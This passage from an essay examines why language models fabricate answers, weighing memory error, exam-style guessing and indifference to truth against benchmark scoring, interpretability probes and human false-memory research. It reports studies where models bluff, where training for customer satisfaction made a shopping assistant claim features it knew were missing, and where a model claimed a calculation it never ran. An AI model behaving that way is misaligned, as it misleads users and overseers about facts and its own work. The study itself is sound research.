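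The tenth benchmark, WildBench, has a language model grade replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Under the grading instructions, a poor reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4 points, and a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or fabrications gets 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than an answer with invented details. Language models also do some or all of the grading on three of the other nine benchmarks, and such graders sometimes accept long wrong answers, which slightly increases the advantage of bluffing.

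Humanity's Last Exam also reports how well models' stated confidence matches their accuracy, but this doesn't measure fabrication. A model that invented every answer and gave each one 0% confidence would be perfectly calibrated.

The survey covered only ten of the hundreds of benchmarks that exist, though developers report results on many of those ten. It is also a year and a half old. Artificial Analysis' net score, which penalises wrong answers, appeared five months after the survey, and Kalai and colleagues note that Anthropic has reported a score of the same kind.

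Kalai and colleagues argue that evaluations contribute to fabrication indirectly, because developers use scores to choose data, training methods and finished models, and so select for guessing over time. To show how this might work, they had four models answer each SimpleQA question twice and replaced the answer with "I don't know" if the two attempts were inconsistent. For Gemini 3 Pro, this check reduced wrong answers from about 28% of questions to about 9%, but it also reduced accuracy from 71% to 61%. Accuracy fell for the other three models as well. A company that competed on accuracy alone would be at a disadvantage if it adopted the check, although the experiment can't show whether any company has rejected such a check for that reason.

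### Shameless guesses

The blogger Scott Alexander makes a bolder version of the comparison in Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* (2026). At school, Alexander filled in "C" on multiple-choice questions he couldn't answer. But he never guessed "Thomas Edison" when a history exam asked who had invented something, though he thinks that would have been right about one time in ten. He also never made up whole essays like the sample he gives, in which Edison invents the cotton gin in 1910 and the citation is to a historian named John Smith. A classmate did something similar in a presentation, and it was so embarrassing that Alexander still remembers it.

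For most students, then, a tiny chance of extra marks isn't worth looking like an idiot. Alexander's explanation for models is that "AIs have no shame", so they guess on the essay as readily as on the multiple-choice question. This explains why some fabrications are so elaborate, which the arithmetic alone does not. LLaMA-2's nonexistent paper on detritivores, complete with a summary, is much like the book by John Smith.

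Alexander thinks the real puzzle is why models ever decline to answer. His explanation is that they start by guessing at everything, because training rewards correct guesses and doesn't punish wrong ones, and that companies then use post-training to reduce the guessing to a level they find acceptable.

Commenters on Astral Codex Ten objected that pretraining does penalize wrong guesses. In pretraining, a model assigns a probability to every possible next word rather than choosing one, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. If the next item is a stranger's birthday, a model with no information does best by giving each of the 365 dates the same probability, for a loss of ln 365, or about 5.9. If it puts 90% on one date and divides the rest evenly among the others, its average loss rises to about 8.2. Pretraining therefore discourages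 bluffing. A definite date appears only when the model has to produce an answer and the software picks one using these probabilities.

Kalai and colleagues' version of the comparison avoids this problem. They explain the errors present after pretraining using a theorem that doesn't assume any reward for guessing, and they use exam marks only to explain why those errors survive post-training.

### Does the model know it is guessing?

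Alexander thinks a model that fabricates an answer knows it's guessing, just as a student who fills in "C" does. His evidence is that when researchers look inside a model that is fabricating, they find activity associated with deception. He originally called the essay "Lies, Not Hallucinations", but friends talked him out of it because a liar has a better answer to hide, which a guessing model doesn't. In his view, a model that names John Smith is giving its best guess while knowing that it's probably wrong.

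One commenter on Astral Codex Ten replied that a model's internal activity can differ between true and false answers without the model knowing which is which. The commenter cites two brain-imaging studies, from 2001 and 2004, in which true and false recollections produced different activity even when people endorsed both equally. If people can believe a false memory despite such a signal in their brains, a similar signal in a model isn't enough to show that it knows it is guessing.

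The birthday example also counts against Alexander's view. The researchers told DeepSeek-V3 to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew the date, yet it gave three different dates. A student who read that instruction and knew they were guessing would have left the answer blank, unless they thought a lucky guess would still earn a mark. DeepSeek-V3 behaved more like a student drilled never to leave a question blank.

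The exam comparison therefore combines two claims. The first is that scoring has favoured models that answer over models that decline. The second is that a model, like a student guessing in an exam, is aware that it doesn't know the answer. The first could be true without the second, because scoring could have trained a habit of answering that involves no such awareness. Only the second would make fabrication fundamentally different from memory error.

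If the claim about scoring is the only one that is true, the exam account and the memory account fit together well. Another commenter pointed out that human memory also involves a trade-off between missing real memories and accepting false ones, as with Schnider's amnesic patients. Marking rules could set how much evidence a model needs before it answers, while the way it stores information determines which wrong answer it gives. That would explain why DeepSeek-V3 gave a date at all, and why the date looked like a birthday.

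### Speech without regard for truth

In his 1986 essay *On Bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished bullshit from lying. A liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it, but a bullshitter pays no attention to it. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes a passage in which Frankfurt writes that bullshitters misrepresent what they are up to, but need not deceive us about the facts or their own beliefs. For example, a candidate who tells every crowd that theirs is the friendliest town in the state may be right about one town, but isn't trying to describe any of them accurately.

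Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied this idea to ChatGPT in 2024. They argue that the program's purpose is to produce text that reads as though a person wrote it, and that truth is not part of that purpose. They conclude that its correct answers are bullshit as much as its wrong ones, because the same process produces both.

Hicks, Humphries and Slater also distinguish two kinds of bullshit. Hard bullshit involves an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing, while soft bullshit involves only indifference to the truth. They are confident that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind, but more tentative about the hard kind, which requires treating the program as having intentions.

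The category of soft bullshit is perhaps too broad. If indifference just means having no attitude toward truth, a pocket calculator is indifferent too, yet people rely on its answers. So we can't use the label to predict how often a machine will be wrong or to work out what would make it more accurate. For that, we need to know whether anything in the machine makes it less likely to produce a statement when the statement is false.

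### A measure of indifference

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, turned the idea into something they could measure. They treat a model as having an "effective belief", meaning the probability it gives to a statement when they ask about it in a multiple-choice question. They then compare that probability with what the model tells a user. Their Bullshit Index is:

BI = 1 − |r|

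where r is the correlation between the model's belief p, a probability from 0 to 1, and its claim y, which is 1 if it asserts the statement and 0 if it denies it. In full:

r = (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ × √(q(1 − q))

Here μ₁ is the model's average belief in the statements it asserts, μ₀ is its average belief in those it denies, σ is the standard deviation of its beliefs, and q is the share of statements it asserts.

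Suppose a model's beliefs in four statements are 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it asserts the first two and denies the others, r is 0.99 and the index is 0.01. A liar who reversed all four claims would also score 0.01, because a liar's claims depend on belief as closely as an honest speaker's do. If the model asserts the statements at 0.9 and 0.1 and denies the other two, its average belief is 0.5 in both groups and the index is 1. The index doesn't depend on whether the beliefs are correct, so a model that sincerely reported false beliefs would score near zero. The index can therefore distinguish honest mistakes from bullshit, which a count of wrong answers can't do.

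Liang and colleagues simulated a shop where an assistant helps a customer choose between three products. The assistant can see product details, but the customer sees only the prices. The researchers made three versions of each of 1,200 scenarios. In one, the assistant knew that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted. In another, it knew that the product lacked the feature, and in the third, it had no information either way. They compared Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, two small models from Meta, with versions trained by reinforcement learning to satisfy customers in the moment.

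Before this training, Llama-3-8b claimed that the product had the feature in 20.9% of cases where it had no information and 11.8% of cases where it had information that the feature was missing. Training raised these figures to 84.5% and 67.9%. When the model had no information, the rate at which it expressed uncertainty fell from 62.3% to 9.7%. The share of responses with the top satisfaction rating rose to more than 80%.

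The index rose by 0.285. According to Liang and colleagues, the training weakened the model's commitment to reporting the truth more than it confused the model about what was true. That would be hard to explain as memory error, since the product details were available and the model's answers to multiple-choice questions still reflected them. But those answers are also outputs, and the effects of training on sales conversations may not have carried over to the multiple-choice format. The gap would then reflect different habits in the two formats, rather than a belief that the model disregards in conversation.

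The direction of the errors also fits indifference poorly. After training, the model claimed a missing feature was present 67.9% of the time, but claimed a present feature was missing only 1.2% of the time. A speaker who ignored the truth would say yes equally often in all three conditions. The truth still made some difference to this model, which said yes 97.8% of the time when the feature was present. It strongly favored the answer that pleased customers, and favored it more when training rewarded their satisfaction.

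The index can't distinguish a lower standard for saying yes from indifference to truth. If the model with beliefs of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 now asserts everything it thinks at least 20% likely, it asserts three statements and denies one. Its claims still depend entirely on its beliefs, but its index rises from 0.01 to 0.35. That is a larger increase than the one Liang and colleagues measured, so a lower standard for saying yes could account for the whole change they found. If the model asserted all four statements, the index would be undefined, because there would be no denials to compare.

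Frankfurt's theory can accommodate errors that lean in one direction, since a salesman who doesn't care about the truth still wants the sale. But then his desire for the sale, rather than his indifference to the truth, predicts which false statements he will make. Unlike Kunda's motivated reasoner, a bullshitter can make a claim without having a case for it that seems convincing.

Liang and colleagues also looked for subtler forms of bullshit, such as vague qualifiers and paltering (using true statements to mislead). On a separate set of 2,400 scenarios, they tested prompts that put the user's interests in conflict with an institution's. Without any further training, unverified claims became about 26 percentage points more common in both GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. However, another language model labelled the responses, and people who labelled a sample barely agreed with one another.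 The shop results are more reliable because the researchers could check each claim against the product details they had supplied.

### Models that decline and correct themselves

The claim that a model is indifferent to truth is hardest to defend when the model declines the questions it would otherwise get wrong. Declining alone isn't enough, because a bullshitter can say "I don't know" at random or to seem modest. In the *Nature* comparison, Kalai and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% of questions. It was right on about 43% of those it answered, while o4-mini, which answered nearly everything, was right on about 21%. If GPT-5-mini knew roughly as much as o4-mini and had declined at random, it should also have been right on about 21% of the questions it answered. So whatever determined which questions it declined was sensitive to whether its answers would be right.

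Users often get a different answer when they tell a model it's wrong, but as a commenter on Astral Codex Ten noted, a new answer is simply a likely way for such a conversation to continue. A model that gave in just as readily when its first answer was right would be showing no concern for accuracy. DeepSeek-R1's letter count is a better example of correction, because spelling the word out first made its answer more accurate without any pressure from a user.

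A defender of the bullshit account could reply that developers have added checks to a process that remains indifferent to truth underneath. That may describe how the systems came about, but the system as a whole is no longer indifferent once the checks influence what a model tells people. The account fits best where checks are missing or where training has rewarded a model for overriding them, as in the simulated shop.

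### What each view predicts

The exam and bullshit accounts also differ from each other. A student who guesses for marks gives the answer they think is most likely to be right, while a bullshitter may give one they would consider unlikely if they thought about it. The table shows what we should expect from a pure case of each, and of the two human failings. For guessing, it assumes a student who wants marks and understands the rules. A trained habit of answering would produce similar errors, but the model wouldn't have to register its ignorance or respond to a new penalty.

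| | Memory error | Motivated reasoning | Guessing for marks | Indifference to truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Where errors fall** | On facts that are rare, poorly stored or easily confused | Wherever a false answer is more convenient, even if the evidence is good | On questions where the answer is uncertain and errors cost little | On any subject, including ones where the truth is available |
| **Which way they lean** | Toward what is typical, familiar or recently suggested | Toward the convenient conclusion | Toward the likeliest answer, and toward answering at all | Toward whatever sounds right or serves another purpose |
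| **Whether ignorance is registered** | Often not, because the false version seems like knowledge | Only partly, because unwelcome evidence gets less attention | Yes | Perhaps, but it makes no difference to the statement |
| **How fabrication responds to stakes** | A penalty for errors brings more caution but no lost details; a stake in one answer changes little | A stake in one answer makes it worse; a penalty for errors may help if it prompts more careful reasoning | It falls as the penalty rises, with answers stopping below the threshold L/(1 + L) | A penalty changes little unless errors also defeat the speaker's purpose |

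## Whether a model registers that it does not know

A student who guesses is aware of not knowing the answer, while someone with a false memory usually isn't. A wrong answer reads the same in both cases, so researchers have looked inside models for signs that they register not knowing.

### Three senses of registering ignorance

"A model registers its ignorance" could mean that the model contains information about the gap in its knowledge, that this information affects its answer, or that the model can report it. Similarly, when a car is low on fuel, a mechanic can measure the level with a dipstick even if nothing in the car responds to it. A car could also be built to cut engine power when the tank is nearly empty, or to show the driver a warning light. It could have the power cut without the light, just as information about a gap could affect a model's answer without the model being able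 to report it.

Researchers look for information in a model about whether it knows an answer by training a probe to predict from its internal activity whether the answer will be wrong. To test whether this information affects the answer, they change the activity and see whether the model declines to answer more or less often. To test whether the model can report the information, they ask how sure it is and compare its stated confidence with its accuracy. A guessing student would pass all three tests, so a successful probe alone doesn't show that a model is guessing as a student does.

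Lacking something is also different from registering the lack. When Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the cosine of a large number without suggesting an answer, the model sometimes claimed to have run a calculation, but its internal activity contained no trace of one. The missing calculation explains why the answer was unreliable, but doesn't show that anything in the model responded to its absence.

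### Familiar names

The best-understood mechanism distinguishes names the model knows from names it doesn't. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma 2, a family of small Google models, about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They used a sparse autoencoder, a program that separates a model's internal activity into thousands of simpler signals, and found one signal that responded to known names, such as Michael Jordan and "Yellow Submarine", and another that responded to unknown ones, such as "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine".

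These signals affected the answers. When the researchers strengthened the unknown-name signal, the smaller version of Gemma 2 declined almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. When they stopped the model from producing that signal, it declined far less often. Strengthening the known-name signal had a weaker effect, but it could make the model invent details about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. The researchers had found both signals in the pretrained model, but the signals also affected the chat version's answers. Post-training seems to have connected existing familiarity signals to the decision to decline.

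Anthropic found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. The model declines to answer by default, because a group of signals that lead it to say it lacks information is active for almost any question. A familiar name switches these signals off, so the model says that Michael Jordan plays basketball but declines to name a sport for Michael Batkin, a name it doesn't recognise. When the researchers artificially activated the signals for a known answer, the model said that Batkin plays chess.

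The same thing can happen without interference. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that Karpathy did not write. His name had weakly activated the signals for known names and answers, which held back the model's default response of declining to answer, so it named a paper that someone in his field might have written. When the researchers suppressed those signals strongly enough, the model declined.

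In this case the model's internal check responded to whether the name was familiar, when it should have responded to whether the fact was available. People do something similar when a face is so familiar that they start an introduction before realising they can't remember the person's name. But people often notice the gap when they reach it, whereas a model can produce a plausible title and continue. This fits memory error well, because the model's internal activity indicated that it had information it lacked.

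The account is incomplete, though. The changes researchers made to both models were large compared with the models' normal activity, and strengthening the unknown-name signals alone did not stop Claude from answering about Michael Jordan.

### False answers that look like recall

Familiarity may also explain why some fabrications are hard to detect from a model's internal states. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) gave two small models 12,293 sentences to complete, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". A model that answers "Chicago" is wrong but is using a real association, because Obama lived and worked there. A model that says Brenda Johnston, an obscure woman, was born in Portland has almost nothing to draw on.

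To separate these errors, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the name to the place where the model produces its answer. They classed an error as "associated" with the name if the block changed the model's predictions more than it did for the average correct answer. For LLaMA-3-8B, 1,406 errors were associated and 7,381 were not. The researchers then tested five ways of telling errors from correct answers, including probes. The AUC (50% for guessing) was 86–93% for unassociated errors and 48–69% for associated ones.

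This result is partly circular, because the researchers defined associated errors by their resemblance to correct recall. But that definition did not guarantee that the probes would fail. If a model separately encoded whether its answers were true, a probe should have been able to detect this in both groups. Cheang and colleagues conclude that internal activity mainly reflects whether a model is recalling something, regardless of whether the result is true.

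Associated errors are more common for famous subjects. Among LLaMA-3-8B's answers about the least popular subjects, 1% were associated errors and 94% were unassociated. Among the most popular, the figures were 14% and 34%, so associated errors made up nearly a third of the mistakes. The prediction that memory errors occur where information is thin is therefore too simple. Plentiful information about a person can also lead to a convincing wrong answer, as when someone remembers a conversation but attributes it to the wrong friend.

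### Declining and not knowing

A probe may predict a model's errors without revealing anything about the model. Questions about minor officials in the 1920s are harder than questions about Einstein, so a program that read only the questions could predict many of the errors. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, therefore trained classifiers on the question text alone and counted only a probe's improvement over the best of them.

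Kazei wrote a test of 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. Of these, 143 were about well-known facts, 153 about obscure facts that were probably in the training data, and 488 about events after the training data's supposed cutoff. Kazei mainly tested Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, which answered 235 questions correctly and 402 incorrectly and declined 147. All 147 were about recent events, even though the model got 156 of the 296 older questions wrong. For example, when asked who won the Oscar for best actor at the 1968 ceremony, it confidently named the wrong man. This model seems to decline more because a question involves a recent date than because it doesn't know the answer.

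The probes read the model's internal state after the question but before the first word of the answer, and predicted whether the model would decline or give a wrong answer. They were more accurate than the best text classifier by 7.4 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 points for Gemma 2 2B. The margin for Llama 3.2 3B was 2.2 points, which could be noise, but on two larger sets of trivia questions a probe that predicted declining was more accurate than the text classifier by 18 and 25 points.

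These probes partly detect how the model is about to start its sentence. When Qwen3-1.7B declines to answer, it almost always uses a phrase such as "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023", and the words that the probe's signal favoured most were versions of "as". The model has to select an opening before writing it, so some trace of that choice must be present. This trace shows that the model is about to decline, but it isn't evidence that the model has registered that it doesn't know.

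Kazei also tried to predict whether answers would be correct, which is closer to testing whether a model registers its ignorance. For Qwen3-1.7B, using the internal state improved on predictions from the question text alone by at most about three points, again within the noise. On the trivia sets, the improvement was 25 and 21 points for Llama, but 4 and 10 for Qwen. Most of Llama's advantage remained when Kazei excluded the questions Llama had declined to answer. A Qwen model larger than Llama did little better than the small one, so size doesn't explain the gap. Kazei thinks the most likely reason is that Llama's developers trained it to decline questions it tended to get wrong, but the two families also differ in other ways.

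Kazei tested whether the signal for declining had any effect by pushing Qwen's internal state along it once, just before the first word. The table gives results for 30 questions of each kind. The push toward declining was 0.9 times the average size of the state, and the push away from declining was 1.2 times that average.

| Original response and what happened to it | Pushed away from declining | No push | Pushed toward declining |
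|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrong answers that began with words typical of declining** | 0% | 10% | 97% |
| **Wrong answers that became refusals** | 10% | 0% | 30% |
| **Refusals that remained refusals** | 17% | 100% | 100% |
| **Refusals that became wrong answers** | 77% | 0% | 0% |
| **Correct answers that remained correct** | 93% | 100% | 57% |

Pushing the state toward declining changed how nearly all the wrong answers began, but only 30% of them became refusals. In the rest, the model wrote something like "As of 2024" and then gave an answer. Writing the opening words for the model, without changing its internal state, worked about as well. Pushing the state toward answering turned most refusals into fabrications and almost none into correct answers, so the model had not been withholding facts it knew. Results for Gemma were similar, and moderate pushes turned 30% to 40% of its wrong answers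 into refusals.

Kazei searched 32,768 signals inside Qwen3-1.7B for one that marked fabrication. One signal was active in every refusal, but also in 49% of the wrong answers. The signals most typical of wrong answers reflected the topic and phrasing of the question. Kazei concludes that this model answers by default and that a fabrication is just an attempt to answer without the fact. Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, declines by default.

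If that's right, Qwen3-1.7B isn't much like a guessing student, because nothing distinguishes its guesses from its other attempts. But the signals captured only about half of the variation in the model's internal activity, and a marker of guessing could be in the other half. The marker might also appear only once the model starts writing its answer. Kazei tested only small models, and larger ones may behave differently.

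### Confidence in larger models

Larger models provide better evidence of a link between a model's confidence and whether it declines to answer. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model, Gemma 3 27B and an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model. They gave 1,000 SimpleQA questions four answer options each. The models first had to choose an answer, and the researchers recorded the probability each model gave its choice. The models then saw the same questions with a fifth option, to decline to answer.

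The researchers described the chance of declining with this formula:

P(decline) = σ(β₀ + β₁C + β₂D)

Here C is the model's confidence in its original choice, and D is how often GPT-4o got the question right over 20 attempts, a measure of how easy the question is. The function σ converts any number into a probability, and the β values are fitted to the data. The model is equally likely to answer or decline when the sum in brackets is zero. If β₀ were 4, β₁ were −10 and D had no effect, this would happen at 40% confidence. The model would decline 12% of the time at 60% confidence and 88% of the time at 20% confidence.

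Confidence had about ten times as much influence on whether a model declined as the other factors the researchers considered, such as the question's subject or how easily a search could find relevant information. The models also used their confidence when told to decline if it fell below a stated threshold, which the researchers varied. This is evidence that a model's information about what it doesn't know affects its answers, at least when it has an explicit option to decline. The prompt for the main test also warned that some questions might have no correct answer and advised caution, which most users' prompts don't do. Even with this prompt, a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, declined only 4% of the time, so the researchers left it out.

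Kumaran and colleagues tested whether low confidence caused Gemma 3 27B to decline to answer. They took 25 questions that the model had answered correctly with high confidence and 25 it had answered correctly with low confidence. They calculated the average difference in internal activity between the two sets, then added or subtracted it while the model responded to other questions. Adding it made the model decline less often, and subtracting it made the model decline more often.

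This experiment is less conclusive than it sounds. The researchers chose the questions by comparing the model's confidence in its answer with the probability it gave to declining. The probability of declining averaged 12% in the high-confidence set and 27% in the low-confidence set. Adding the difference between the sets may therefore have made the model less likely to decline directly, apart from any effect on its confidence. A better test would take the difference from questions that don't offer the option to decline, then check whether adding it still changed how often the model declined when it could.

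### Asking the model

Kumaran and colleagues also showed each model its answer and asked it to rate its confidence in one of ten categories, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings helped predict whether the model would decline to answer, even after accounting for the probability it had assigned to its answer. But the ratings were worse than that probability at separating right answers from wrong ones. The models could report something relevant to their ignorance, but their reports left out some of the information available to them.

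The model's rating of its own answer may not have been a report on its own state. A model that sees a question and a proposed answer can judge whether the answer looks right, whoever gave it. A comparison with outsiders, like Nisbett and Bellows', would help test this. A second model of similar ability would rate the first model's answers. If its ratings predicted the first model's errors and refusals as well as the first model's own ratings did, there would be no reason to think that the first model had used information about its own state.

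Knowledge also seems to help models recognise false statements. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (2025), models caught a larger share of false statements like those they produce themselves in areas where they had more correct answers. Self-report is therefore least useful where models know least, which is where people most need it. Someone who knows little about a subject has the same trouble telling which of their beliefs about it are wrong.

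### Neurons for answering, and signs of deception

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for fabrication in individual neurons, the small units that make up much of a model's network. They asked six models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, the same trivia questions ten times each. They kept 1,000 questions that a model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without declining to answer, then trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart using as few neurons as possible.

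The classifiers used fewer than one in a thousand of each model's neurons. On trivia questions they were right 70% to 84% of the time, compared with 56% to 68% when they used the same number of randomly chosen neurons. On questions about things that don't exist, such as a medicine called "volor pri octacap", they were right 72% to 97% of the time for five of the six models. For the sixth, Llama 3.1 8B, they were right 43% of the time, which was worse than with random neurons.

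When the researchers amplified these neurons, models generally became more likely to go along with whatever the prompt contained. They accepted false premises, as in a question about the colour of a cat's feathers, followed misleading documents, gave up correct answers when a user objected, and complied with harmful requests. Gao and colleagues call this tendency "over-compliance" and regard fabrication as one form of it, in which a model invents an answer because a question calls for one.

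That seems to favour a motive to please over faulty memory. But the neurons also predicted fabrication in the pretrained versions of the models, and post-training had changed them little. A pretrained model hasn't yet learned to serve users, so it may be simpler to describe the behaviour as a tendency to continue a text in the direction it suggests. The effects were also uneven, and in some tests compliance fell at certain levels of amplification, perhaps because the amplification had pushed the models into states they never normally enter.

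These results also bear on Scott Alexander's argument that models know they are guessing when they fabricate, which he bases on the models showing activity associated with deception. If a few neurons influence invented answers, flattery and harmful compliance, activity found by comparing lies with honest statements may not be specific to deception. It might reflect doubt, since a model that states a falsehood on request has also said something its knowledge doesn't support.

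One test would be to have a model guess openly, for example by saying that it doesn't know Kalai's birthday but guesses 3 July. That answer would not be deceptive. If the activity were just as strong as when the model states the date as fact, it would be a sign of uncertainty. If the activity appeared only when the model hid its uncertainty, Alexander's view would have much stronger support.

### True and false memories in the brain

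A commenter replied to Alexander that an internal difference between true and false answers doesn't rule out sincere error, because human brains show such differences too. In *Can medial temporal lobe regions distinguish true from false?*, Cabeza, Rao and colleagues (2001) had 12 students watch a video of people reading lists of related words. The students then said, in a brain scanner, which words they had heard. They accepted 88% of the words from the lists, 80% of related words that were not on the lists, and 12% of unrelated words.

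The hippocampus, which is essential for memory, responded equally to the real words and the falsely remembered ones. A neighbouring region, the left parahippocampal gyrus, responded more to the real words, and responded to the false ones as it did to new words. Cabeza and colleagues suggest that the hippocampus was retrieving the meaning of the lists, which the false words shared, while the other region was retrieving what the students had seen and heard, which did not include the false words. The students' brains therefore held information that could have distinguished the false memories from the real ones, but the students mostly accepted the false ones anyway.

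Slotnick and Schacter (2004), in *A sensory signature that distinguishes true from false memories*, found a similar pattern with abstract shapes. Their 12 participants recognised 64% of the shapes they had studied and falsely recognised 56% of similar ones. They said they were sure about 48% of the old shapes and 46% of the similar ones, so confidence didn't separate the two. But early visual areas were more active during true recognition than during false recognition. These areas were about as active when people failed to recognise an old shape as when they recognised one, which suggests that the activity was an unconscious trace of having seen it. Slotnick and Schacter allow that a little of this information may have reached awareness, since people accepted old shapes slightly more often than similar ones.

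Later reviews differ on how reliable this pattern is. *False memories in forensic psychology* reports that several studies consistently link sensory areas more closely to true memories than to false ones. *Evidence of memory from brain data* calls the overall support mixed and stresses how much the brain activity for true and false memories overlaps. But even a modest difference is enough to support the reply to Alexander.

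False memory feels different from deception. *True and False DRM Memories* notes that people who falsely remember a word as being on a list often don't feel that they are answering untruthfully. In one study, they could even say which of two voices had spoken the word, though neither had. A student who bluffs in an exam doesn't experience the answer as a memory. Researchers can't check for such an experience in a model, so they must rely on whether information about the error changes what the model does and says.

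### What an internal signal supports

The memory comparison is strongest for errors about familiar subjects. When Claude credited Karpathy with someone else's paper, its signals for a known name responded rather like the students' hippocampus, to something familiar even though the particular detail was false. The associated errors in Cheang and colleagues' study are even closer to sincere misremembering, since their probes could barely distinguish these errors from correct answers.

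Guessing is a better description when a model has almost no information about the answer. In Cheang and colleagues' unassociated errors, the models spread their probabilities over many possible answers, as DeepSeek-V3's three scattered birthdays would suggest. But the sentences they had to complete stopped where a city or a name had to follow, so the models had no natural way to decline. A person made to finish the same sentences would also guess. Kumaran and colleagues' models could decline, and tended to do so when their confidence was low. When such a model's confidence is just above its threshold for answering and its answer is wrong, the error resembles a calculated guess.

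Even then, a model only partly resembles a student, because it could apply a confidence threshold out of trained habit. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 sometimes stated answers it was unsure about, which could reflect either a deliberate bluff or a threshold set too low.

Indifference to truth poorly describes a model whose refusals follow its confidence. It describes Qwen3-1.7B better, because that model attempted every older question and its internal state was a poor guide to which answers were right. But a system that can't tell its errors from its knowledge isn't ignoring the truth as a salesman does. It is like someone with a sincere false memory, who can't tell them apart either.

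This evidence supports the comparison to motivated reasoning least. Probes can partly predict when a model will switch to a suggested answer, but that concerns the suggestion's influence, not whether the model registers that it does not know. To support a motive, researchers would need to find that, at the same level of internal doubt, a model refuses to answer when no answer is convenient and answers confidently when one is.

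## Whether fabrication follows reward

If a model declines to answer when its confidence falls below some threshold, rewards may help set that threshold. They could do so while the model is answering, if the prompt gives the penalty for a mistake, or earlier, if training favoured models that always answered. Rewards could also influence which false answers a model gives, rather than how many. Psychologists have used small sums of money to study both effects in people, and the two effects have different explanations.

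### Penalties and human memory

*Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy* (Koriat and Goldsmith, 1996) divides answering from memory into three steps. A person finds the best answer they can, judges how likely it is to be right, and gives it only if that likelihood is above a threshold. The threshold depends on how serious a mistake would be, so a witness under oath should set it higher than someone telling a story at dinner.

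They tested this account on 71 students at the University of Haifa with 60 general-knowledge questions, such as who the first emperor of Rome was. The students first had to answer every question, guessing if necessary, and rate their confidence in each answer. They then took the test again, but could skip questions. A right answer now earned one shekel, about 50 US cents at the time. A wrong answer cost some students one shekel and others ten. Half the students wrote their own answers, and the rest chose from five options.

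Students who wrote their own answers got 46.7% right when they had to answer every question. When they could skip questions, 76.4% of the answers they gave were right with the small penalty and 88.1% with the large one. Over 60 questions, that is about 32 wrong answers without a penalty, 7 with the small one and 3 with the large one. Right answers also fell, from about 28 to 23, because students held back some correct ones.

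The penalties made students more selective but did not improve their memories. Earlier studies had mostly found that paying people for each extra item they recalled didn't help them recall more. These results fit the prediction that a penalty makes a forgetful witness more cautious without bringing back a lost detail.

Students relied heavily on their confidence to decide what to answer. On average, they had been 89% sure of the answers they later gave and 29% sure of those they withheld. Koriat and Goldsmith used this pattern to estimate how confident each student had to be to give an answer. Among students who wrote their own answers, this threshold averaged 50% with the small penalty and 80% with the large one. The thresholds that would have earned the most money, from the formula L/(1 + L), were 50% and 91%. The students therefore raised their thresholds for the large penalty, but not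 quite enough. They may have been less careful because the researchers had promised that nobody would have to pay for a net loss.

The participants in this experiment had no reason to want one Roman rather than another to be the first emperor, so a drop in false answers when mistakes carry a larger penalty is not evidence of motivated reasoning. Ordinary memory errors, plus a judgment about which memories to trust, can explain the drop.

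### Errors that a penalty can't catch

This kind of caution works only if people can tell which of their answers are doubtful. In a second experiment, Koriat and Goldsmith gave 30 students 90 questions and compared their answers to 30 that tend to mislead people with their answers to 30 ordinary ones. Asked for the capital of Australia, for example, many people confidently say Sydney instead of Canberra. Students lost as much for a wrong answer as they earned for a right one.

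The students' confidence averaged 32% on the misleading questions and 31% on the ordinary ones, but they got only 12% of the misleading questions right, compared with 28% of the ordinary ones. Confidence was a good guide to which answers were right on the ordinary questions, with a correlation of 0.90, but the correlation was only 0.26 on the misleading ones.

The students still used their confidence to decide what to answer. On the misleading questions, they were 67% sure of the answers they gave and 15% sure of those they withheld. Their confidence threshold for answering was about the same as on ordinary questions. They were applying a sensible rule to bad information, so a penalty could do little to deter a student who felt certain that the answer was Sydney.

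Like people, language models make errors based on real associations, such as giving Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace. Cheang and colleagues found that these errors looked much like correct recall inside a model. If models misremember as people do, telling them that wrong answers will be penalized should remove few of these errors. It should remove many more of the errors they make when they have almost no information about the subject, as with an obscure person's birthplace. Researchers would have to count the two kinds of error separately, because a combined total would hide this difference.

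### Paying partisans to be accurate

Money can also change which wrong answers people give. Americans often report that the economy is doing better when their own party holds the presidency. In 1988, at the end of Ronald Reagan's presidency, a national survey asked whether unemployment had improved since 1980. The rate had fallen from 7.1% to 5.5%, but only about 30% of strong Democrats said it had improved, compared with more than 80% of strong Republicans.

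Such answers could be sincere false beliefs, perhaps because people notice and remember news that flatters their party. In *You Cannot be Serious*, Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) tested whether people instead give answers that suit their party even when they know, or could work out, a better one. They asked two national samples for economic facts such as the unemployment rate and the size of the federal debt. They offered no "don't know" option, encouraged people to guess, and limited the time per question to keep them from looking up the answers.

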